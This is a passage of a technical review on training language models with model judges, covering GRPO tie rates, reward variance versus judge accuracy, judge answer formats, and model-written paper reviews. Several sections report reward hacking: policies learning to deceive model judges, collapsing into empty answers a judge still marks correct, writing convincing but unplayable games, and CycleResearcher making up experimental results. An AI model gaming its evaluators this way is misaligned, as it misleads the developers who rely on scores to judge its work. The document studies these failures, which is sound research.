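When all the outputs in a group get the same score, the group has no direct effect on the policy, but it leaves fewer groups in the batch to learn from. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of G outputs ties with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that one output passes (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). For groups of eight, that is less than 1% if half of the outputs pass but 43% if nine in ten do. A generous judge with a fixed pass mark therefore wastes much of the computing time on tied groups.

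*Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two ways to handle tied groups, in which every response to a prompt gets the same score. The algorithm DAPO discards these groups after scoring and generates new ones until the batch is full, which takes extra computing time. GRESO uses results from earlier in training to predict which prompts will produce tied groups and skips those prompts in advance.

Discarding tied groups may not improve the policy much. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) trained agents to search the web. A version that kept only groups with mixed results but chose its questions at random did about as well as ordinary GRPO. The full method also chose questions that the policy was likely to get right only some of the time.

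Filtering out groups with tied scores doesn't protect against noise. In a robot-control experiment, *Prism-GRPO* (2026) added a random number to each reward. Groups in which every attempt had succeeded or every attempt had failed then almost never tied, so the filter kept them, even though their rewards differed only by the random numbers. Random variation in a judge's scores would have the same effect. A better filter would skip any group whose scores vary no more than the judge's repeated scores of a single output.

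When all the attempts in a group end in the same result, another option is to rely on a judge's assessment of the individual steps. *TRCA* (2026) does this and sets the advantage from the result to zero. This can distinguish a nearly successful attempt from a hopeless one, but only if the judge can tell good steps from bad.

### Judges trained on close comparisons

Developers can also train a judge to tell similar drafts apart. Han and colleagues built 6,000 groups of solutions for this purpose. Each group had one good solution and several copies into which a model had inserted a specific flaw, such as a missing case or a wrong unit. Their judge learned both to predict rubric scores and to score the good solution above the flawed copies.

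On mathematics problems outside its training data, this judge gave good solutions an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.27. It scored the good solution higher in 99% of pairs. These figures probably overstate its ability, because the same process produced the flaws in the training and test solutions, and a real policy makes other mistakes.

Better separation also didn't guarantee better training. When Han and colleagues added the trained judge's score directly to the test result, without multiplying it by the uplift, the trained system solved 51.5% of the programming tasks, no better than with the prompted judge that nearly always gave full marks and slightly worse than with no judge at all. A judge can give high scores to reasoning that doesn't help the model that has to use it.

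## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A more accurate judge does not always train a better model. How much the model improves also depends on how far apart the judge's scores are for the model's own outputs, and on which mistakes the judge makes. In experiments with small models, accuracy alone has been a poor predictor of which judge will train the best model.

### Accuracy and reward variance

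In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the theoretical case for this. They studied reward models trained on human preferences, but their theorems apply to any source of scores, including model judges.

They define accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model puts in the right order. The right order is that of the true reward, an ideal score that captures what people want. Accuracy ignores the distance between scores, which is what reward variance measures:

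reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)² over the outputs that the policy writes for a prompt

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three drafts. One judge scores them 4, 6 and 8, and another scores them 6.9, 7 and 7.1. Both judges rank the three drafts with perfect accuracy, but the reward variance is 2.67 for the first judge and 0.0067 for the second.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the judge. If a judge separates excellent proofs from good ones but gives every bad proof a 2, the reward variance is zero for a policy that writes only bad proofs.

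### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum for the time t that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount:

t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts and uses the policy as it was before training. C depends on the size of the increase, the maximum output length, the penalty for drifting from the original model, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The minimum time applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training. If the spread of a judge's scores shrinks to a tenth of what it was, the variance falls to a hundredth and the minimum time becomes 4.6 times as long.

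The reason is easiest to see in a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output and converts these numbers into probabilities. Training moves each number in proportion to its gradient, which for output y is

gradient for y = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the output's probability and r(y) its reward. If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, the second factor is close to zero for each of them. For unlikely outputs, the first factor is close to zero. The length of the whole gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards, so compressed scores leave training with almost no slope to climb.

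Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and the higher derivatives, which control how quickly it changes, also vanish. The gradient therefore can't grow quickly once the policy moves, so the policy's probabilities and the average of any reward over its outputs barely change for a long time. For tabular policies, their proof gives a stricter minimum time, with a power of −1/2, so the same compression makes it ten times as long.

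*MMR1* (2025) proves that when a model is trained with REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm, the expected improvement from each update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This guarantee applies only to the reward used in training, which may not match the true reward.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can be slow

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still give them all nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues used this to prove that for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training take arbitrarily long. There is also a very inaccurate one that makes training much faster. It gives one good output a high reward and orders all the others incorrectly. With 1,000 possible outputs, it would order at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy would quickly learn to write the good output.

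The theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because a policy trained long enough on an inaccurate reward can exploit the reward's errors.

Another theorem shows that the best reward model can differ between policies. For example, one reward model might reward only good answer A, and another only good answer B. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model but slowly from the second, which gives nearly all of the policy's outputs the same low reward.

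All these proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few outputs per prompt. The theorem with the power of −1/3 applies to ordinary language models, but the results about accurate reward models and different policies apply only to tabular policies.

A reward model can be perfectly accurate with almost no variance only if its scale is very fine. When scores are whole numbers, compressing them into a narrow range produces ties. Under Razin and colleagues' definition of accuracy, a tie is an error whenever the true rewards differ. For most model judges, compression therefore lowers accuracy as well as variance.

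### What the experiments found

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model from 2023, with several reward models. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training examples came from Pythia's own outputs. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which reduced the variance of those scores but kept the order of the outputs for each prompt.

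| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of examples from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the less accurate models did better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

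The next table shows how well each property of the six reward models predicted the gain in true reward after the first of six training rounds. The last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of output.

| Pearson correlation with the gain | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
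| Pythia-1B, different initial training | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance predicted the gain well only in the first experiment, but in all four experiments, combining it with accuracy predicted the gain better than either measure alone. Each correlation comes from just six reward models. One of them was designed to be accurate and slow, which makes accuracy look less useful than it would be among ordinary reward models.

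Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on policies with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows the gain in true reward for three of the policies, along with each reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
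| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model was different for each of the three policies. High reward variance, like high accuracy, does not by itself make a reward model effective for training. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies, and the scores it gave them rose the most during training. But it was also the least accurate on their outputs, and training on it raised the true reward less than training on most of the others did.

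### Does this apply to GRPO?

Most of these experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares the scores of outputs for the same prompt but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out any compression that shrinks all the score differences for a prompt by the same factor.

Using GRPO would have changed Razin and colleagues' main experiment, in which the policy wrote two outputs per prompt. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring output an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the difference between their rewards. Only the order of the rewards matters, so the compressed version of ArmoRM should have trained the policy about as well as ArmoRM itself. Razin and colleagues tested the compressed version only with RLOO.

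If variance is low because the policy rarely writes anything the judge would score differently, dividing can't help. When only 1% of a policy's outputs would score higher than the rest, 92% of groups of eight contain none of them, so all the scores in those groups tie.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of GRPO's update is still proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group with one pass in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a group with four passes, so its update is about two thirds as large, other things being equal. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the update would be less than half as large.

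Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of public reward models using GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was the best reward model for Pythia-1B, and it had the lowest reward variance of the four. For Llama-3.2-1B, the differences were too small to rank the reward models. But the highest variance was at most 1.4 times the lowest, so this experiment provides little evidence about severely compressed scores.

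With GRPO, the practical concern is less the variance itself than how many scores tie and how much of the remaining spread is noise.

### Some mistakes matter more than others

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, shows that some errors in a reward are harmless and others help. An error rarely matters if the policy almost never writes the output it affects. It also rarely matters if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's average reward, because training makes such outputs less likely anyway.

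A judge's error can help training by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs. Suppose the policy produces the best output, with a true reward of 1, 0.1% of the time and a mediocre one, with a true reward of 0.8, 10% of the time. Every other output has a true reward of −1. By the gradient formula above, training at first pushes up the mediocre output about 89 times as strongly as the best one, because the policy produces it more often. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre output for a very long time. If the judge wrongly gives that output −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

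The same mechanism can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward usually worked. Rubrics also give credit for each criterion separately, so they may carry the same risk.

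Shang and colleagues also measured how well accuracy predicts training results in practice, using 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They then tried a measure that excludes errors in which the wrongly preferred output still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

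### Judges with different answer formats

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied prompted judges instead of trained reward models, and used GRPO. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer open-ended medical or scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge decided which criteria each answer met. The reward was

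reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the reward.

Zhang and colleagues used about 17,000 training questions in medicine and 16,000 in science. For each field, they tested the policies on 500 held-out questions and a separate benchmark, HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers. Two policies, two judges and four test sets gave 16 comparisons for each change to the judge's format.

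They also recorded the tie rate, which is the share of pairs of answers in a group that get the same reward, averaged over groups. In their example, six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The six tied answers form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6%. GRPO would give each of the six an advantage of 0.47, the answer with 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the answer with 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy would learn to avoid the worst answer but would learn nothing about which of the six is best.

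The table shows how often each change improved the trained policy's test score, the tie rate and the judge's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured ties and accuracy in eight settings, one for each combination of policy, judge and field.

| Change to the judge's format | Better policy | Fewer ties | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 of 16 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
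| Critique after the verdict instead of before | 12 of 16 | 2 of 8 | at least 5 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call instead of one call each | 6 of 16 | 1 of 8 | at most 1 of 8 |

Using scores from 0 to 10 affected judge accuracy and training results in opposite ways. With GPT-OSS-20B, the judge became less accurate in all four settings, but training produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the judge became more accurate in three of four settings, but training produced better policies in only three of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of the finer scores to fewer ties.

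The advantage is small, though, averaging 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 over the 16 comparisons, and 1.1 points with GPT-OSS-20B. If the format made no difference, ten or more wins out of 16 would happen about 23% of the time. The two accuracy figures also aren't strictly comparable, because a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a score of 7 counts as 80% right when the correct score is 9.

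### Critiques and batches

In this study, policies usually did better when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. Judges often write the critique first, because reasoning before the verdict is thought to improve it. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, putting the verdict first gave better results in all eight comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, it gave better results in four, worse in two and equal in two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match.

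These results also show that fewer ties don't guarantee better training. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, putting the critique first led to fewer ties but worse policies in all four settings, possibly because critiques vary from call to call and so break ties partly at random. The judges' verdicts were most consistent between calls when they wrote no critique, which fits this explanation.

Asking the judge for a critique after its verdict produced better policies in most comparisons than asking for a verdict alone. With GPT-OSS-20B judging Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, it also cut the tie rate from 69.4% to 36.2%. Since a critique written after the verdict can't influence it, the request to justify the verdict may itself have changed the verdict. Some of these differences could also be chance, especially as the tie rates come from one training run per setting.

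Judging all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but it generally made the judge less accurate and increased ties. The effect was largest when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct judged Qwen3-1.7B's scientific answers. The tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of groups in which all eight answers tied rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, yet the policy's test scores fell by only 1.1 and 2.2 points. The small judge also became more lenient, particularly on criteria near the beginning and middle of the rubric.

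Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both the policy and the judge. Finer scores did better than coarser ones in three of four comparisons, as did giving the verdict before the critique rather than after it. Judging all the criteria at once did better in two.

Language models, rather than people, judged both accuracy and the final results. A panel of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 provided the reference verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained policies. GPT-OSS-120B may have similar preferences to GPT-OSS-20B, which would bias the grades towards policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

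Another experiment shows that a better judge can raise a policy's grades without necessarily improving its answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes small judges trained on verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B and then used to train policies. Policies trained with judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first readily learned reward hacking, which means raising their scores without doing better work. Policies trained with judges that did reason earned high ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, but they had learned to write outputs that deceive model judges. They also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, by deceiving its judge.

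### Choosing a judge by its correlation with reviewers

Researchers usually measure a judge's correlation with human reviewers across papers by different authors on different subjects. GRPO uses the judge to compare drafts that one policy wrote for the same prompt, which is a different and often harder task.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variance in both sets of scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). Given these figures, a judge that couldn't tell responses to the same prompt apart would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

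GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg used the scores to pick the best of the four responses, the gain over a random choice was 21% of what perfect choices would have achieved. On a separate set of pairs, having GPT-5 compare responses directly raised this share from 21% to 61%, though some of the pairs were deliberately easy. Landesberg didn't test training, but GRPO also depends on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

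Accuracy is most useful for selection, often called best-of-N, in which the reward model chooses among finished responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response, however close together its scores are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts how well reward models select responses. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. A test that identifies the best judge for selection may therefore not identify the best one for training.

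A judge's correlation with reviewers is also measured on work that the policy didn't write. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, ranking the five trained reward models by accuracy gave nearly opposite orders on the standard dataset and on the policy's own outputs. The most accurate model on the dataset was the least accurate on the policy's outputs, and it also had the lowest variance. Testing a judge on conference papers by human authors may be just as misleading if the judge will then score a small model's drafts.

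A judge that agrees well with human ratings on average can also make errors that a model learns to exploit in training. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate interactive lessons. Under an early version of the reward, the policy learned to write games that looked convincing but couldn't be played. The developers then added a program that operates each page and penalises those that don't work, and the share of pages that human testers found unusable fell from 25% to 10%. If broken games are rare in the sample used to test a judge, overrating them will barely lower its correlation with human ratings, even though training can make them common.

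A high correlation with reviewers is therefore a reason to consider a judge, but not enough to choose it for training. A better test would use several drafts per prompt from the policy being trained. Experts would compare the drafts for each prompt, and developers would check how often the judge agrees with them, how often it ties, and how noisy its scores are. Because even these measures predict training results imperfectly, developers should make the final choice by doing a short training run with each candidate judge and having people assess the resulting policies.

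## What happens when systems are trained or revised to raise review scores?

Systems trained or revised to earn higher review scores usually do, but people who read the results tend to see a smaller improvement, or none. The meaning of a higher score depends on whether the system is a reviewer or an author. Some researchers train a model reviewer and reward it for ratings or comments like those of human reviewers, so a higher reward means it has become more like them, at least on the measure used. Others train a model to write papers, or have one revise them, with a model reviewer's score as the target. That model becomes better at getting high scores from the model reviewer, which may or may not make its papers better.

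### Rewarding a reviewer for matching human ratings

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to read a paper and write a review with a rating from 1 to 10. Half of the reward depends mainly on the rating:

rating reward = exp[−(human mean − model's rating)² / (2σ²)]

An exact match earns 1, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If σ were 1 point, a rating 1 point off would earn 0.61, and one 2 points off would earn 0.14. Reviews that leave out required parts lose some of this reward. The other half comes from a judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which compares the review with a reference review of the same paper. The model earns 1 if the judge prefers its review and 0 otherwise.

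A model can get much of the rating reward without assessing papers. Many of the mean human ratings in the training data were between 5 and 6. A model that gave every paper a 5.5 would be within half a point of those ratings and, with σ at 1, receive a reward of at least 0.88 for each. To make this strategy less rewarding, Zeng and colleagues removed many of the papers rated 5 to 6 and repeated papers with more extreme ratings.

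That wasn't enough by itself, because the ratings still collapsed to around 6 when reinforcement learning started from the ordinary Qwen model. The researchers blame the model's tendency to give high ratings, which made the rewards for its early attempts uninformative. They got ratings across the whole scale only by first fine-tuning the model on reviews of ICLR 2024 papers.

| Stage of training | Mean squared error | Spearman |
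|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.02 | 0.16 |
| After fine-tuning on reviews | 2.83 | 0.34 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the error. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the ranking of the papers, which prompting and rescaling hardly change. The typical error was still about 1.6 points. The correlation with human scores would also be lower for ordinary submissions, because Zeng and colleagues chose 472 ICLR 2025 papers whose mean human scores were spread about evenly over the scale.

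More accurate ratings didn't bring better reviews. Llama 3.3 70B graded the reviews' analytical depth on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave them 3.99 after fine-tuning, 3.96 after reinforcement learning without the judge's half of the reward, and 4.18 after reinforcement learning with both halves. This shows that training on one model's preferences can raise the grades another model gives, but people might not see the same improvement.

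### Rewarding the text of a review

Other researchers reward only the text of the review. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B. Most of the reward is the sum of nine scores between 0 and 1, for aspects such as criticism, praise, suggestions and discussion of the methods. Two further rewards check whether the review agrees with notes about the paper's figures and novelty, which other models prepared. Each is

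correspondence = sentences that agree with the notes / sentences on the subject of the notes

and is 0 if the review doesn't mention the subject. A review with one safe remark about a figure therefore earns full marks, while a review with ten remarks, nine of which agree with the notes, earns 0.9. The classifiers that label the sentences also make many mistakes.

The trained model had a higher total score across the nine aspects than six other systems, four of them built on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. But training mostly rewarded this same total, so the result doesn't show that people would find the reviews better. Criticism was the only aspect whose score fell during training. This can happen when scores are added together, because gains on other aspects can outweigh a loss in criticism. But authors and editors need criticism more than praise.

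Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that each correspondence reward improved the quality it targeted, but their results for novelty don't support this. Novelty correspondence was highest, at 0.58, in the version with neither reward, compared with 0.56 with both and 0.52 with only the novelty reward. The whole dataset has just 234 manuscripts, so these small differences may be due to chance.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 72,000 examples. They left out human ratings because public ratings usually date from after the discussion, when a reviewer's views may have changed since the original review. They also decided against using a prompted judge as a source of reward. To show why, they had such a judge compare the trained model's reviews with the original model's, three times in each order.

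| Trained model's win rate | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Reversed order | 35% | 25% | 45% |

The judge's verdicts changed with the order of the reviews and from one run to the next. All six win rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 comparisons per run. With that few comparisons, the win rate of a judge that chose at random would typically vary by about 11 points, much as it did here. The judge might be more consistent when one review is clearly better, but reinforcement learning mostly compares similar outputs, so the judge's inconsistency on similar reviews is a good reason not to use it as a reward.

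Instead, Su and colleagues used a reward with four parts. POLAR-7B, a reward model that compares a text with a reference, scores how closely the review resembles a human review of the same paper. Simple rules cover the format and the number of literature searches. A program checks the citations against the log of the reviewing model's searches and penalises any review that cites a paper the model didn't find.

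| | Original model | InternReviewer | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human review | −2.36 | −0.91 | −2.05 |
| Citations found in the search log | −0.82 | 0.86 | −0.46 |
| People preferred it to a human review | 80% | 85% | 90% |

Training greatly improved the two qualities it rewarded, but people's preference for the reviews rose by only 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance if the annotators made few comparisons. People's preference for reviews by GPT-5.2, which was not trained on this reward, was slightly higher, even though those reviews resembled human ones much less. Ranking the five tested models by resemblance to human reviews gives the same order as ranking them by people's preferences, except for the model trained to increase that resemblance.

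The improvement in citations is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But the program checks only whether the model found the cited paper, not whether the paper supports the point.

### Rewarding a writer with a reviewer's score

The best-known system that trains the author is described by Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*. Its reviewer, CycleReviewer, is a version of Mistral Large 2 fine-tuned on about 4,200 ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews. The policy, CycleResearcher, comes in three sizes and first learns to write by imitating accepted papers. The two models then go through a loop:

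1. The policy receives the reference list of a recent machine learning paper, with abstracts, and writes three papers based on it.
2. CycleReviewer simulates a panel of reviewers for each paper and averages their scores.
3. The papers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair.
4. Training makes the better-scoring paper more likely relative to the other one.
5. The updated policy writes new papers, and the loop repeats.

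Step 4 uses a method called SimPO, which minimises

loss = −log logistic[β × (average log-probability of the better paper − average log-probability of the worse paper) − γ]

The averages are over the tokens in each paper, so length alone gives neither paper an advantage. The constant β sets the scale, and γ is the target margin between the better paper and the worse one. As in GRPO with groups of two, only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the difference. A second term in the loss rewards the policy for assigning a high probability to the better paper. Without this term, the policy produced repetitive text.

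To save time, the policy made up its experimental results. CycleReviewer could therefore reward results for looking convincing, but not for being true.

The table compares CycleReviewer's scores with ratings from people. ICLR's reviewers rated the human-written papers, and three experts rated ten papers from each of the two AI systems. AI Scientist is an earlier system that relies on prompting.

| Papers | CycleReviewer | People |
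|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| ICLR 2024 submissions | | 5.5 |
| Preprints by human authors | 5.24 | |
| CycleResearcher-12B before reinforcement learning | 5.12 | |
| CycleResearcher-12B after reinforcement learning | 5.36 | |
| CycleResearcher-12B, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by only 0.24 points. Having CycleReviewer pick the best of 100 drafts raised it by another 1.66. CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points higher than accepted conference papers, but human experts rated them 1.6 points lower than accepted ICLR papers. The experts didn't rate any unselected drafts, so selection may still have improved the papers somewhat.

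CycleReviewer had seemed to judge human-written papers well. It predicted 74% of ICLR's decisions correctly, nearly as many as an individual reviewer's ratings did (75%). Weng and colleagues also report that its error was 27% lower than an individual reviewer's, although the errors they list, 0.92 and 1.16 points, give a reduction of 21%. Comparing errors this way favours any judge whose scores stay near the average. These tests also couldn't measure how well CycleReviewer would judge papers selected for the high scores it gave them.

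Most of the later reinforcement learning systems train reviewers. Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey lists four reinforcement learning systems, and only CycleResearcher trains a writer. Su and colleagues suggest using their reviewer to provide a quality signal for machine-written manuscripts, or training reviewer and author models against each other.

### Why scores rise faster than quality

Over-optimisation means pursuing an imperfect measure so hard that it stops reflecting what it was meant to measure. The simplest case is selection. Suppose that

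judge's score = quality + error

The draft with the highest score probably has above-average quality, but it probably also has an error in its favour. If both are normally distributed and independent, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

where the variances are among the drafts that the judge chooses from. In CycleResearcher's case, selection raised the score by 1.66 points. If a quarter of the variance in the drafts' scores came from quality, their quality would have risen by only about 0.4 points. This is regression to the mean again, with the judge's errors in place of the reviewers'.

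In this simple case, stricter selection still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. Training can have worse results because it changes what the policy writes. At first, many changes, such as stating the main result clearly, raise both the score and the quality. As the policy runs out of these, the changes that still raise the score increasingly exploit the judge's errors, and some make the work worse. For example, a policy that overstates its findings may gain points from a judge that rewards confident claims without checking them.

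The policy's outputs also become less like the work the judge was tested on, so the judge's errors may grow. Quality can then fall while the score keeps rising. The true reward sometimes fell in this way in Razin and colleagues' longer training runs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a policy collapsed into nearly empty answers. Its model judge still marked them as correct, even though it had the reference answers.

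Developers can limit over-optimisation by penalising drift from the original model or by stopping training early. To know when to stop, they need people to rate new outputs during training, because the judge's scores won't reveal the problem.

### Do people prefer the papers that models score higher?

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this without training a policy. The researchers took 100 ICLR submissions on ten topics and had two DeepSeek models write a matching paper for each from the same keywords. A model then reviewed all 200 papers in a simulated conference with three reviewers, a rebuttal and an area chair. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) did the main reviewing, and two other models repeated the reviews.

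| Model reviewer | Average for human papers | Average for model-written papers | Human paper scored higher | Model-written paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

All three reviewers scored the model-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on average. ICLR had accepted 41 of the human papers, so they weren't unusually weak. No one ran the experiments in the model-written papers. A model predicted the results, and Li and colleagues capped the predicted improvements at those reported in the matching human paper.

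Two human annotators with graduate-level training judged the 15 pairs in which the reviewer had favoured the model-written paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. They did not know who had written the papers. They chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

These percentages come from only 30 judgements, of which 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the model's and 3 were ties. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would happen about a quarter of the time, so the check doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers. It is better evidence that they don't share the model reviewer's preference, because if people chose the model's paper, say, 70% of the time, it would be very unlikely to win only 10 of the 27 untied judgements.

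People should disagree with the reviewer more often on the pairs with the largest gaps than on typical pairs, because the largest gaps tend to occur where the reviewer's errors happened to favour the model-written paper. A random sample of pairs would show how common the disagreement is.

Li and colleagues also had models revise low-scoring papers in response to the model reviews. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 4.99 to 5.29 for human-written papers and from 5.37 to 5.80 for model-written papers. The other two reviewers' scores rose by about 0.3 points. Part of the increase may be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected human-written papers that all three reviewers had scored below 6.

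The researchers then examined 230 complaints that appeared in reviews of the original papers but not of the revised ones. Of these, 56 asked for things that rewriting couldn't provide, such as new baselines. Annotators found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the other 174, which Li and colleagues present as support for the higher scores. The revisions did fix real problems, but about two thirds of the 230 complaints disappeared without being resolved, and a score that rises because a reviewer no longer mentions a problem doesn't mean that the paper is better. Some complaints may have vanished by chance, since a model can raise different points each time it reviews a paper.

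Rewording alone can also raise scores. In another test, a model polished the writing of human-written papers without changing their content or results. When it polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

Scores also depended on a paper's subject. Li and colleagues paired papers about the failures or risks of models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human rating. The three model reviewers scored the papers on failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Repeated revision did little to raise these scores, and GPT-5.5's average for a group of such papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions. A policy that chose its own subjects and was rewarded with one of these reviewers' scores could learn to avoid studying what goes wrong with AI systems.

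### Rewriting papers to please a model reviewer

Rewriting papers can raise their review scores even when the papers weren't chosen for having low scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random. A model rewrote each paper using its source file and a model-written review, without human oversight or new experiments, and a model then reviewed the new version. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

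Across all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), the score rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is about half the 0.87-point gap between GPT-5's scores for accepted and rejected papers in Fichtl and colleagues' sample from the same conference. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's did with all three reviewers, and the two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did.

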